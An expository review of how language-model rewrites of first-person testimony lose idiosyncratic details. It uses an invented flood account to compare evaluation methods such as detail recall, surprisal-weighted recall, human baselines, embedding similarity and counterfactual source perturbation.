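# Loss of specific detail when language models rewrite first-person accounts

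## What it means for a rewrite to lose detail

A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. People use these assistants to polish or shorten their own writing, including testimony, which is a first-person account of something the writer lived through. A model can rewrite such an account without adding anything false and still lose the details that made it the writer's own, such as an odd fact, an exact word or the reason they gave. How often that happens, and whether the training that turns a language model into an assistant makes it worse, are empirical questions. Much of the closest evidence comes from summaries, fiction and question answering, so applying it to testimony requires some care.

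In an invented account of a flood, a woman writes, "When the water came up I carried my mother's sewing machine upstairs before the photographs, because she still owed eleven payments on it." A rewrite might generalise this to "When the flood came, I moved some family belongings upstairs." It might substitute something more typical, such as "When the water came up I carried the family photographs upstairs first, because nothing could replace them." Or it might repeat her sentence in full and add an invented detail, such as "and my hands were shaking".

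### What can happen to a detail

A detail is one separately checkable piece of an account: a name, a time, an object, a quantity, a quoted phrase, or a stated reason. The woman's sentence contains at least five (the sewing machine, its owner, the order in which she saved things, the debt as her reason, and the number eleven). Some details are idiosyncratic, meaning that few comparable accounts contain them. The eleven payments still owed on the sewing machine are idiosyncratic, whereas rescued photographs are common in flood stories.

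Five things can happen to a detail when a model rewrites the text around it. The table follows the eleven payments through each.

| Outcome | What the rewrite has in its place | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | "she still owed eleven payments on it" | Yes |
| Omitted | nothing about money | Nothing to support |
| Generalised | "she was still paying for it" | Yes |
| Replaced by a typical detail | "it was a family heirloom" | No |
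| Joined by a fabricated detail | "she still owed eleven payments on it, and the shop had rung twice that week" | No |

*HALoGEN* (2025), a benchmark for invented content in model output, classifies the errors models make when they simplify a text as insertions, substitutions or deletions. The scheme in the table is similar, but it also separates details that disappear from details that become vaguer, and substitutions that make a detail more ordinary from those that don't.

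### Why a check for false statements passes

Most automatic checks on summaries look for hallucinations, statements that the source does not support. *Averaging Bias* (2026) prints a typical instruction, which gives a judging model the source and one sentence of the summary and asks whether the source supports every factual claim in that sentence. "I moved some family belongings upstairs" passes even if the source specifies a sewing machine, because the judging model is not asked what the sentence leaves out. *TrueBrief* (2026) points out that very short summaries therefore tend to score high on faithfulness while omitting much of what a reader needs.

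Some evaluators' rules explicitly allow a summary to leave out specific details. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a panel of models to advise human annotators on whether a summary was faithful. They instructed the panel to treat a sentence as factually consistent even if it omitted "one, some or all" specific details or replaced specific terms with broader ones. This is reasonable for a faithfulness score, since they scored completeness separately, as the share of a document's key facts that a summary contains. On English documents, GPT-4o and Gemma 2, both models from 2024, had nearly equal faithfulness scores of 86 and 87 percent, but GPT-4o's summaries contained 50 percent of the key facts and Gemma 2's contained 37 percent. Summaries are meant to leave things out, so neither completeness score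 shows a fault by itself, but a reader who saw only the faithfulness scores would have missed the difference between the models.

Cases from fiction are closer to testimony, because characters talk about their own lives. *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can spot errors in summaries of novels. Its annotation rules do not count simplified motives, smoothed tone, blurred identities or broadly described events as errors. In one worked example, an emperor tells an aide that he had the least trouble in the years when he worked from the aide's annotated digests of state papers. The summary says that he recalls their time together with nostalgia, and the rules class this as a broad description rather than a hallucination. In another case, a girl and a boy both suffer discrimination because their parents were murderers, and the summary says that they have "similar experiences". The reference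 judgement calls the phrase somewhat vague but still gives the summary four points out of five.

Stated reasons are especially easy to lose. Under the same rules, annotators accept any true cause that a summary offers, whether direct, indirect or fundamental. A summary could attribute the rescue of the sewing machine to the rising water and omit the eleven payments, and annotators would record no error.

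Typical substitution fails in both ways. The sentence that says the photographs were saved first removes an unusual detail, as an omission would, and adds a false one, as a fabrication would. The *LongNovel* rules do catch the false detail, since they count it as an error when a summary of *Sense and Sensibility* turns Edward Ferrars into Robert Ferrars, or when another summary turns 20,600 examination candidates into 26,000. But an editor who then deletes the photographs corrects the false statement without restoring the sewing machine.

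Papers use the word "hallucination" differently. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) applies a ten-part error scheme to summaries of financial texts, and the scheme includes over-generalisation and dropped qualifiers. *HAD* (2025) lists omitted information as a type of hallucination. So a claim that a rewrite is free of hallucinations means little until one knows which scheme the judges used. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) separates hallucination from omission, which is clearer, but it counts as omitted only the names, numbers and other entities that a human-written summary contains and the model's summary lacks. It doesn't count any detail that the human summariser also left out. For testimony, it is better to compare the rewrite with the source itself and count as an omission any detail of the source that the rewrite lacks.

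### Content and voice

The facts, reasons and quoted words discussed so far are details of an account's content. An account also has a voice, which lies in its contractions, hesitations, repetitions and rhythm, and a rewrite can lose either the content or the voice while keeping the other.

van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, had three commercial models rewrite 300 personal narratives, drawn from oral histories, written recollections and social media. One narrator, after a break-up, had written "I can't stop crying". GPT-5.4 made it "I cannot stop crying". The fact is intact and the sentence has stiffened. The reverse is just as easy to construct. "When the water came up I just grabbed what I could, you know?" sounds like someone talking, and it contains nothing of what the woman with the sewing machine said.

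Many studies of rewriting measure only voice. All thirteen of van Nuenen's main markers are stylistic, among them comma frequency, word length and the density of first-person pronouns. The only check on content compares whole texts, by converting each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Originals and rewrites had an average similarity between 0.84 and 0.90, against 0.22 for random pairs, and van Nuenen concludes that the models changed form far more than content. That conclusion is fair for the general drift of a story, but the scores are weak evidence about single details, because a text of some 240 words can lose a number or a reason and still be about the same thing. Checks for false statements, in turn, don't measure voice. *Averaging Bias*, for example, instructs its judging model to accept stylistic paraphrase.

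The line between a change of style and a fabrication is not always clear. In another of van Nuenen's examples, the narrator notices that a stranger on a chat server has taken the name "disgusting trash", worries, and writes to them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, instructed to preserve the author's voice, kept the name, which is the kind of odd detail a rewrite might be expected to lose. But it also added "Something inside me shifted", which has no counterpart in the quoted original. van Nuenen treats the addition as a matter of style, but it is also a claim about what a real person felt, and read that way it is a fabrication.

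### Regression toward the generic, and even loss

Any shortening drops details, so a low count of surviving details does not prove that a model favours generic ones. Suppose a model condenses an account with four unusual details and sixteen common ones to ten details. An even loss would leave about two unusual details and eight common ones, whereas if the model drops unusual details first, the remaining ten may all be common. Detail recall, the share of the source's details that survive, is 50 percent in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a separate count of the unusual details.

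Rewriting a text without being asked to shorten it is a cleaner test, because the model has no need to drop anything to save space. In van Nuenen's narratives, style regressed toward a middle register. Contractions became rarer in the transcribed oral histories and slightly more common in the recollections that were already formal. Counts of contractions can't show whether facts and reasons change in the same way.

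Human summaries can show regression too. A person summarising for a flood-relief office might well drop the eleven payments. Min and colleagues built that kind of selection into their measure of completeness. For interviews, they wanted background, main arguments, supporting examples, counterarguments and conclusions, and they had models screen out key facts that were true but trivial. An odd fact may never get onto such a list. What counts as trivial depends on the purpose of the summary, and the person who gave a testimony may disagree about it with the person who condenses it. A fair test of a model must therefore compare what it drops with what people drop when they do the same job.

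### How an assistant is made

The suspicion that training makes the problem worse could refer to several kinds of training. An assistant starts as a base model, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages of training, says that such a model "does not answer you. It continues you." Given the flood account and a request to tidy it, a base model might continue the story instead of editing it.

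Post-training turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to imitate good responses to instructions. If those responses include smooth, general rewrites, the model can learn to write that way at this step, before anyone has expressed a preference between two answers.

In preference training, people rank several answers to the same request. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first use these rankings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. The assistant then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the assistant more likely to give high-scoring answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on pairs of preferred and rejected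 answers, as *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains.

Language models can also act as judges. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 picked the winning and losing responses in 125,000 of the preference pairs for OLMo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the weights and training data.

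OLMo 3's last training stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code that has to pass a set of tests. A rewritten flood story has no known answer to check against, though training on other tasks may still change how the model writes. Nobody can tell which of these stages caused a difference by comparing only a base model and a finished assistant.

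### Mode collapse

Researchers often connect preference training with mode collapse, the narrowing of a model's outputs to a few likely forms. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) defines collapse as a model's answers to a prompt repeating or resembling one another more often than answers from the population they should represent. The paper estimates how similar two independent model answers to the same prompt are likely to be, then divides by the same estimate for people. A ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective choices as the human data. Before fine-tuning, three of four small assistant models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on survey questions. On programming tasks, the four ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and at least one was more varied than the human programmers, so collapse needs to be tested for each model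 and task rather than assumed.

The narrowing also becomes visible only when many answers are compared, since each collapsed answer may be excellent, as *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared sixteen outputs per prompt at successive stages of OLMo 3's training. In the versions that had gone through supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the wording generally stayed as varied as before or became more so, while the meanings converged.

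Loss of detail is a relation between one source and one rewrite, whereas diversity is a relation among rewrites. If a model rewrites the flood sentence sixteen times and returns the same sentence each time, including the sewing machine and the eleven payments, the rewrites have no diversity but lose no detail. Sixteen different sentences about heirlooms, pets and wedding albums would be diverse, even though every one of them left out the details of the original account.

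The two problems could still share a cause. A strong pull toward likely text might override an unlikely detail even when the prompt contains it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, studied a related case. They trained three models toward one side of disagreements about cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism, and tracked both what each model chose by default and whether it could still take the other side when prompted to. As training went on, the models soon mostly chose the trained side by default, and they increasingly failed even to recognise which answer matched the opposing view. Further training on recognition alone restored much of their ability to follow the prompt but left the narrow default mostly in place. Although the prompts named a value to argue from rather than a fact to preserve, the results make it plausible that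 training can weaken a model's ability to use what the prompt contains. They also show that the narrowness of a model's defaults is not a reliable measure of how much of this ability it has lost.

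## How the loss can be measured

Faithfulness checks miss omissions because they test whether the source supports what is in the rewrite. To find omissions, an evaluator has to list the source's details and look for each one in the rewrite.

A longer version of the flood account, still invented, illustrates the difference:

> It had rained for two days. The water came into the house at night and the power went off. We carried what we could upstairs. I took my mother's sewing machine up before the photographs, because she still owed eleven payments on it. The neighbour's goat spent the night on our stairs. In the morning a boat came for us, and the man in it said, "No saucepans."

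A model might turn it into this:

> After two days of rain, water entered our house at night and the power failed. We carried what we could upstairs, and the neighbour's goat spent the night on the stairs. In the morning a boat came for us.

The rewrite passes a faithfulness check because everything in it is true to the source, but it omits three of the account's ten details. Six of the ten are common in flood stories: the days of rain, the water in the house, the hour, the power cut, carrying things upstairs and the boat. The other four are rare: the sewing machine going up before the photographs, the eleven payments given as the reason, the goat, and the boatman's words. The rewrite keeps the six common details and the goat, so its detail recall, the share of the source's details that it keeps, is 7/10, or 0.7.

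### Listing the details and matching them

Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) built three automatic versions of the source-side check in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*. The checks are designed for answers that a model writes from a set of background texts, but the score has the same form as detail recall. It is the number of source statements that the answer covers, divided by the number covered plus the number missed.

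The first version splits both texts into single statements and uses a language model to judge which statements entail which. A source statement counts as covered only if something in the answer entails it. A faithfulness test checks the opposite direction, so it can miss detail lost to generalisation. Suppose the source says that eleven payments remained on the sewing machine, and the rewrite says that "she was still paying for it". The source entails the rewrite, so the rewrite passes a faithfulness test, but the source-side check records a loss because the rewrite does not entail that eleven payments remained.

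The second version turns the texts into questions, answers each question from both sides and compares the answers. In the third, a single model receives all the texts at once and lists what the answer covers and misses. When Dejl and colleagues checked 50 outputs of each version by hand, they found 48 percent of the entailment outputs fully correct, 66 percent of the question-based ones and 88 percent of the single-step ones. The entailment version is less accurate because it judges each pair of statements without context. It also needs many judgements. By their formula, comparing the ten flood details with the seven in the rewrite would take 230.

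On long background texts, the single-step version sometimes failed to match two equivalent statements because their wording differed. This weakness matters more for rewriting than for question answering. A rewrite changes the wording almost everywhere, so the same error would make details look dropped when the model had only rephrased them. Anyone who automates the matching therefore needs to check a sample by hand.

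If a language model draws up the list, it may also leave out the goat, and no later comparison against the list will show whether the rewrite kept it. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) argue that splitting notes into facts with a model can drop or alter clinical details, which is partly why *OmitEHR*, their system for finding omissions in hospital summaries, uses the record's own sentences. How finely the evaluator splits the text also changes the score, so recall scores are comparable only when they come from the same list. The ten-detail count treats the sewing-machine sentence as two details, while a finer count would find five. Dejl and colleagues scored the same model, gpt-oss-120b, at 0.71 with their question-based version and 0.83 with the single-step one, and they attribute the difference to the finer grain of the questions.

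### Giving rare details more weight

Detail recall gives the goat and the power cut equal weight, so it cannot show which kind of detail a model drops. Details can be weighted by *surprisal*, a measure from information theory. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) defines surprisal as the negative logarithm of an event's probability, so rarer events have higher surprisal. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. For testimony, the probability can be the share of comparable accounts that contain the detail. If half of all flood accounts mention a power cut, the power cut has a surprisal of −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit. If one account in 64 mentions an animal on the stairs, the goat has a surprisal of −log₂(1/64) = 6 bits.

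Suppose each of the six common details appears in half of comparable accounts, and each of the four rare ones appears in one account out of 64. Each common detail then carries 1 bit and each rare one carries 6, so the source contains 6 × 1 + 4 × 6 = 30 bits. The rewrite keeps all six common details and one rare one, for a total of 6 + 6 = 12 bits. Its weighted recall is 12/30, or 0.4, while its plain recall is 7/10, or 0.7.

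The gap between those two numbers is the sign of regression toward the generic. If every detail were equally likely to survive, weighted and plain recall would be equal on average, whatever the weights. Plain recall exceeds weighted recall only when the surviving details are, on the whole, the more common ones. A single rewrite can still show a gap by chance, so the evidence has to come from many accounts. Of the 120 ways to drop three details out of ten, four remove three rare details, so this result would occur in about one in 30 rewrites even if all details were equally likely to be lost.

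Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) use a similar measure for a different purpose in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* They want a model that is unsure of a fact to say something vaguer instead of something wrong, so they measure how much information the vaguer answer keeps. They estimate the information in a claim from how far it narrows down the people or things that fit it. For instance, "born in London" narrows the set of all people to those born there. Their score, called coverage, is the information in the revised text divided by the information in the original.

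This approach gives partial credit for generalisation. If one flood account in 16 mentions an unpaid debt on something the family saved, then "she was still paying for it" carries 4 of the 6 bits in the detail about the eleven payments. But the coverage formula adds up every claim in the revised text. That works for Goren and colleagues because their revised texts are deliberate abstractions of the originals. A rewritten testimony could replace a detail with an equally rare fabricated one, and the total would not change, so the evaluator has to match each detail to the source before adding up its bits.

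The weights depend on how accurately rarity is estimated. In a collection of 100 flood accounts, a detail with a true share of one in 64 may turn up once, twice or not at all. A detail that appears in one account out of 100 gets 6.6 bits, and one that appears in one account out of 10,000 gets 13.3, so the size of the collection limits the weight of the rarest details. The choice of comparison accounts also affects the weights, since a rescued sewing machine would be less remarkable in a street of dressmakers. Adding the bits assumes that the details are independent. Someone who saves a sewing machine before the photographs probably has a practical reason, so the debt is less surprising once the reader knows about the machine.

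If the collection of real accounts is small, an evaluator can use a model to generate comparison texts. *Echoes in AI* (2025) scores how rare a plot element is among alternative versions of a story that a model produces, and reports that human-written stories contain many elements that models rarely or never produce. An evaluator could similarly have a model write a few hundred flood accounts and count how many include a given detail, such as a goat. Weights based on these counts would reflect what is rare for the model, which is not quite the same as what is rare among flood survivors. But they would show fairly directly whether rewriting makes an account more like what the model would have written without seeing it.

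### A human rewrite of the same length

A gap of 0.3 still doesn't show that the model did anything a person would not have done. A careful person asked to cut the account to 39 words, the length of the model's rewrite, might also have dropped the saucepans. The control is a rewrite of the same source by a person who has the same instruction and the same number of words. Here is an invented one, also of 39 words:

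> The water came in at night. We carried things upstairs, and I took my mother's sewing machine before the photographs, because she owed eleven payments on it. In the morning a boat came, and the man said, "No saucepans."

| Detail | Bits | Model's rewrite | Person's rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days of rain | 1 | Kept | Lost |
| Water in the house | 1 | Kept | Kept |
| At night | 1 | Kept | Kept |
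| Power cut | 1 | Kept | Lost |
| Carrying things upstairs | 1 | Kept | Kept |
| The boat | 1 | Kept | Kept |
| Sewing machine before photographs | 6 | Lost | Kept |
| Eleven payments as the reason | 6 | Lost | Kept |
| The goat on the stairs | 6 | Kept | Lost |
| "No saucepans" | 6 | Lost | Kept |
| **Detail recall** | | **0.7** | **0.7** |
| **Weighted recall** | | **12/30 = 0.40** | **22/30 = 0.73** |

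Both rewrites keep seven details, so only the weighted score distinguishes them. If people's rewrites showed the same gap as the model's, the cause would be the task of shortening, not the model. A real study would need several people to rewrite each account, because one person's choices are not a baseline.

The lengths have to match because length alone changes which details appear. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) had models summarise texts at lengths from 10 to 200 words and tested which questions could be answered from each summary. For reports of medical trials, even the 10-word summaries tended to convey what the study was about and which condition it treated. The study design and the statistical significance of the results mostly appeared only at 100 words or more. The paper also found that how common a kind of information is in a genre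 does not by itself predict whether models keep it. This may not hold for odd facts in a life story, which are quite different from the kinds of information in trial reports.

In *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization*, Gong, Sur and colleagues (2026) use a model to turn a source into layers of questions, from its main points down to finer ones, and count how many questions in each layer a summary leaves unanswered. Repeating this for summaries of increasing length gives a curve of loss against length, so summarisers can be compared at the same length. They also calculate the best possible curve for each layer, assuming that all its questions count equally, so the best summary keeps the facts that take the fewest words to state.

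That calculation points to length as a confounding factor. "At night" takes two words, whereas the eleven payments and what they explain take about eight. If rare details usually need more words, a person or model writing concisely will drop them first, even without any preference for typical details. A human rewrite of equal length controls for this, because the person has the same word limit.

Memory research has a method for scoring human baselines at scale. *Large-scale study of human memory for meaningful narratives* (2023) divided stories into clauses, had people recall the stories, and used a language model to mark which clauses each person reproduced. The researchers checked the model's scoring against their own. The stories follow the structure of spoken first-person accounts, but a language model wrote nearly all of them, so they may contain few of the specific details that matter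 here. Recalling a story is also harder than rewriting one with the text available.

### What memory researchers count

Psychologists have long counted the details in personal accounts, most often with the Autobiographical Interview, which Brian Levine and colleagues introduced in 2002. A participant describes one remembered event as fully as possible, and trained raters mark up the text following a manual. *Automated scoring of the autobiographical interview with natural language processing* (van Genugten and Schacter, 2024) summarises the manual's rules. *Internal details* are the event's time and place and the people, objects, actions, thoughts and sensations in it. *External details* are everything else, mainly general facts, other events, repetitions and asides. "He had a hat" counts as one detail and "he had a brown hat" as two.

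The manual provides a tested way to make the list needed for a source-side check. In the datasets that van Genugten and Schacter collected, most measures of agreement between raters were above 0.8. The method is slow, taking about ten minutes per memory.

Used on its own, though, the interview only counts the details in one text and doesn't compare two texts. If a rewrite replaces the sewing machine with the family photographs, the number of internal details stays the same, and if it adds shaking hands, the number goes up. Counting only internal details, as memory studies usually do, could also miss the debt on the sewing machine, which a rater could reasonably call external because it is a standing fact about the household. Mair, Poirier and Conway (2024), in *Nonepisodic Autobiographical Memory Details Reflect Attempts to Tell a Good Story*, argue that external details help people tell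 a story well. In testimony, they may also explain why people acted as they did, so a test for lost detail should count both kinds.

To automate the scoring, van Genugten and Schacter trained a small language model to estimate how much of each sentence is internal. Their program then counts words instead of details, because the two counts are closely correlated in the hand-scored data (on average, 0.92 for internal and 0.94 for external content). Across six sets of narratives, the program's results correlated with human counts at 0.67 to 0.89 for internal details and 0.33 to 0.80 for external ones.

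The word-count shortcut works for what people say unaided, but it is unreliable for rewrites. "We gathered together whatever belongings we could manage to carry" is longer than "I took my mother's sewing machine up" but contains less specific detail. Punctuation can also affect the program's scores. The program often confused internal and external content in one set of spoken memories, many of which the transcribers had barely punctuated. When the researchers added punctuation by hand to 100 of them, the confusion largely disappeared for internal details. A model that tidies a transcript also punctuates it, so the score could change between source and rewrite even if every detail survived.

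Larger language models can count details directly. Welch, Schelkun and colleagues (2025), in *Rich autobiographical memory recall benefits from both novelty and similarity*, had GPT-4 divide 657 descriptions of everyday events into pieces and classify each piece. Its counts of event details correlated with those of human raters at 0.71. Kleiman, Rader and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Scoring of Narrative Recall Assessments Using Large Language Models*, tested a task closer to comparing a rewrite with its source. They had GPT-4o score how well 28 people retold a standard story and found correlations of about 0.65 with human scores. These correlations compare totals, so they don't show whether the models credited the same details as the human raters, and weighted recall depends on that.

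### Specificity and concreteness

Other scores rate how specific a text is without counting its details. In the Autobiographical Memory Task, a participant reads a cue word and writes down a memory, and raters sort the reply into one of five types. A specific memory describes a single event that lasted less than a day, a categoric memory describes something that happened repeatedly, and an extended memory describes something that lasted longer than a day. The other two types are associations that are not memories and replies that contain no memory.

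Mistica, Haylock and colleagues (2024), in *A natural language model to automate scoring of autobiographical memories*, trained a classifier on 17,632 such replies. It assigned the five types with 95.7 percent accuracy in cross-validation, and it separated specific from non-specific memories with 85 percent accuracy on a new set of 5,880 replies. Human labels are an imperfect standard. A researcher rescored 826 replies on which the classifier and the original raters disagreed, and agreed with the classifier on 64 percent of them.

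This classifier would detect one important kind of generalisation. If a rewrite turned the night of the flood into "whenever the river rose, we carried our things upstairs", the label would change from specific to categoric. But a rewrite that lost all four rare details would still be labelled specific, because it would still describe one event on one night.

Concreteness scores measure how far a text refers to things that people can see, hear or touch. Researchers can also score concreteness by hand. *A novel scoring protocol reveals age related differences* separates concrete and perceptual content from abstract reflection in people's accounts of past events. Both methods can detect a change from "sewing machine" to "belongings", but not typical substitution, such as replacing the sewing machine with photographs, because both objects are concrete. Fabrication can raise the score, since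 invented details such as shaking hands are also concrete. Goren and colleagues make a related criticism of work on chatbots and question answering, where evaluators often treat more specific answers as better without weighing the risk that the extra detail is wrong.

### Why similarity scores stay high

Many researchers compare texts using embeddings, which represent each text as a vector, or list of numbers. Van Nuenen's similarity scores for personal narratives are based on embeddings. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the texts are, and a value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way. The method takes little compute and can give paraphrases high scores, but a rewrite that loses a detail can also score high.

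A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the account's vector were the sum of ten unrelated vectors of equal length, one for each flood detail. Dropping one detail would leave a cosine similarity to the original of √(9/10), or about 0.95, and dropping three would leave √(7/10), or about 0.84. The details of a real account all concern the same event, so their vectors are related. If each pair had a similarity of 0.5, dropping three details would leave about 0.98. Under either assumption, the result is the same whether the model drops the rain, the hour and the power cut or the sewing machine, the payments and the saucepans. Real embedding models do not simply add up details, but the calculation shows how a shared topic can hide a loss.

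Tests on real models show similar insensitivity. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grant funding that differ by two words and have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98. *Sentence Smith* (2025) edited sentences in controlled ways and counted how often the edits confused embedding models. Negations confused the models in 29 percent of cases, and edits that left information underspecified did so in 10 percent. The second figure is more relevant to generalisation, but it comes from single sentences, where a lost detail makes up more of the text than it would in a full account.

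Reordering is another weakness. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists changes that alter a sentence's meaning but barely change its wording, such as swapping subject and object. "I took the photographs up before my mother's sewing machine" uses the same words as the source but reverses what the woman did. *What is in a name?* (2025) found that names sometimes led embedding models to rate passages with different meanings as more similar than passages with the same meaning, and that replacing the names with neutral labels improved the results. A rewrite that kept every name but little else might therefore score higher than it should.

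Simple word overlap is sometimes more sensitive than embedding models. *SAGE* (2025) tested whether similarity scores fall as they should when someone degrades a text by increasing amounts. In one group of tests, word overlap scored 0.94 to 0.97 out of 1, while three commercial embedding models scored 0.70 to 0.81. In another group, its lead was smaller and in some cases disappeared. But word overlap counts every paraphrase as a loss, and it would give the reversed sewing-machine sentence almost a perfect score.

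Embeddings work better for coarser comparisons. *Event Segmentation Applications in Large Language Model Enabled Automated Recall Assessments* (2025) divided stories into events and compared the embedding of each event with what people later recalled. Recalls matched their own stories far better than other stories. This is good evidence that the method can identify which story someone is retelling, but a rewrite could omit the eleven payments and still pass this test.

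### Changing the source and watching the rewrite

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, avoid searching the rewrite altogether. Their method alters one fact in the source, leaves the rewrite as it is and measures whether the rewrite becomes less probable. To test for the eleven payments, an evaluator would give a language model the original account followed by the rewrite and record the average log-probability that the model assigns to each token of the rewrite. The evaluator would then change "eleven payments" to "four payments" in the source and repeat the calculation:

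Δ = (average log-probability given the original source) − (average log-probability given the altered source)

If the rewrite mentions eleven payments, it conflicts with the altered source, so its probability falls and Δ is large. If the rewrite leaves the debt out, changing the number of payments in the source should make little difference, so a small Δ suggests an omission. Averaging Δ over several replacements, such as four, seven and twenty payments, makes the result depend less on any one of them.

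The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. In each pair, one summary contained a chosen fact and the other did not. Many of the second summaries generalise the fact instead of deleting it: "titanium" becomes "lighter alloy" and "nearly three quarters" becomes "a large share". The test is therefore relevant to losses that faithfulness checks miss. The researchers report accuracy as AUROC, which here is the chance that the method ranks a random summary without its fact as more likely to have an omission than a random summary with it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

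With up to three replacements per fact, the method scored between 0.764 and 0.825 on four open-weight models. The best method that used only the finished texts scored 0.640. The single-replacement version fell to between 0.533 and 0.553 when its replacements belonged to other examples, so the signal depends on changing the right fact.

Much of the method's performance also depends on wording. The researchers reworded the chosen facts in the source without changing their meaning, and subtracted the effect of the rewording from the effect of a real change. On the 76 pairs with usable paraphrases, the AUROC of the single-replacement version then fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. That is no better than the 0.640 of the best text-only method, although the figures come from slightly different sets of pairs. In one example, replacing "simple" with "straightforward" reversed the ranking. This is a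 serious weakness for measuring loss in rewrites, because a model can preserve a detail in entirely new words.

The method also performed unevenly across kinds of detail. On one model, the single-replacement version scored 0.888 on quantities but only 0.719 on the reasons for decisions, which are among the details that faithfulness checks most easily miss. It wrongly ranked one pair in which "two years" had become "several years". The groups contain only 20 to 24 pairs each, and an automated audit found construction faults in 12 of the 80 pairs, though excluding those had little effect on the main results. Karkehabadi and colleagues also leave open which facts to test, so someone still has to decide that the eleven payments are worth checking. For now, the method is probably most useful as an additional check on numbers.

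### When a salience filter removes the unusual

Long accounts contain more details than anyone wants to check, so many systems first select the ones that matter. Lin and colleagues make that selection a separate step. They define *salience* as the probability that a clinician would include a sentence's content in a summary of the patient's stay, and *coverage* as whether the summary being checked contains that content. An omission is a sentence with high salience and no coverage.

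The salience model was trained on notes from 5,000 hospital admissions, containing 2.9 million sentences, and the summaries clinicians had written. For a new patient, the model ranks the sentences in the notes by salience, and a language model checks the top 100 against the new summary. On held-out admissions, the ranking reached an AUROC of 0.828, compared with 0.806 for a language model that judged salience without this training. Both figures measure agreement with labels assigned by another language model, and those labels agreed only moderately with clinicians' labels.

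In a blinded test, two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked omissions reported for each of 25 summaries. At least one clinician confirmed 56.4 percent of the omissions, and both confirmed 28.4 percent. For a system that relied on a language model throughout, the figures were 33.2 and 6.8 percent. The test didn't measure how many omissions went unreported, which would have required clinicians to read the complete records.

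The coverage check would miss some of the detail lost from testimony. It labels each sentence 0 if the summary contains nothing related to it, 1 if the sentence supports something in the summary but adds a value, time or method that the summary lacks, and 2 if the summary contains the same fact. The system reports only sentences labelled 0. The sentence about the sewing machine supports the rewrite's "We carried what we could upstairs" and adds what the woman carried and why, so it would most likely be labelled 1 and go unreported. A check for lost detail would have to report sentences labelled 1 as well.

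The other problem is that a salience model trained on past summaries learns what summaries usually contain. One trained on earlier flood statements would probably rank the rain, the water and the boat highly and put the goat and the eleven payments near the bottom. If the filter then kept the top six of the ten details, all six could be common ones. The language model's rewrite contains all six, so its recall would rise from 0.7 to 1.0 and the results would no longer show the regression toward the generic.

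The more general methods also use filters of this kind. Dejl and colleagues discard source statements that score low for relevance to the user's question before comparing anything, and their question-based version also makes the remaining questions more general. Gong and colleagues build only the upper layers of their hierarchy, which hold the broader points. These choices make sense for answering questions about a document, but in a study of lost detail they can remove the very details that need to be compared.

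Dropping the filter and relying on rarity alone would create a different distortion, because a detail can be rare but unimportant. The boat's registration number might appear in no other account and matter to nobody, yet it would count for more than the sewing machine. *SemTrace* (2026) is a method for tracing whether a model has had access to a protected document. It selects facts by scoring each one for importance, support in the source, ease of verification, natural expression and rarity in comparison texts, and it penalises facts that overlap. A measure for testimony could similarly combine rarity and importance.

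The person who gave the account would then be the best judge of which details matter. The woman in the example could mark the details she would not want to lose before seeing any rewrite, and the evaluator could report recall for those details alongside the plain and weighted scores for the full list.

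## Experiments in full-length rewriting

In three recent papers, researchers had models rewrite human-written texts without telling them to shorten the texts. The researchers measured style, vocabulary and the similarity of whole texts, but did not count details. They disagree about whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. All three papers print sample rewrites, which allow a small check of what happened to particular facts and reasons.

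### Three hundred personal narratives

Van Nuenen's study is the closest of the three to testimony. It uses 300 first-person narratives, averaging 244 words, from EmpathicStories, a collection built to study empathy. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every narrative under three prompts, producing 2,700 rewrites. One prompt was "Please rewrite the following story." Another asked the model to improve the story while preserving its meaning, and the third asked it to improve the story while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone".

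Under the plain improvement prompt, each of van Nuenen's thirteen style markers moved in the same direction in all three models. On average, first-person pronouns fell by 9 percent in frequency and function words such as "the" and "of" by 8 percent. Words became 8.5 percent longer, and one standard measure of vocabulary diversity rose by 53 percent. Commas increased by two-thirds, and the share of texts with at least one dash rose from 26 to 72 percent. Words for emotions became 14 percent more frequent.

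The size of the changes varied by model. Van Nuenen expresses each change as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The average change across the markers was 0.60 for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini.

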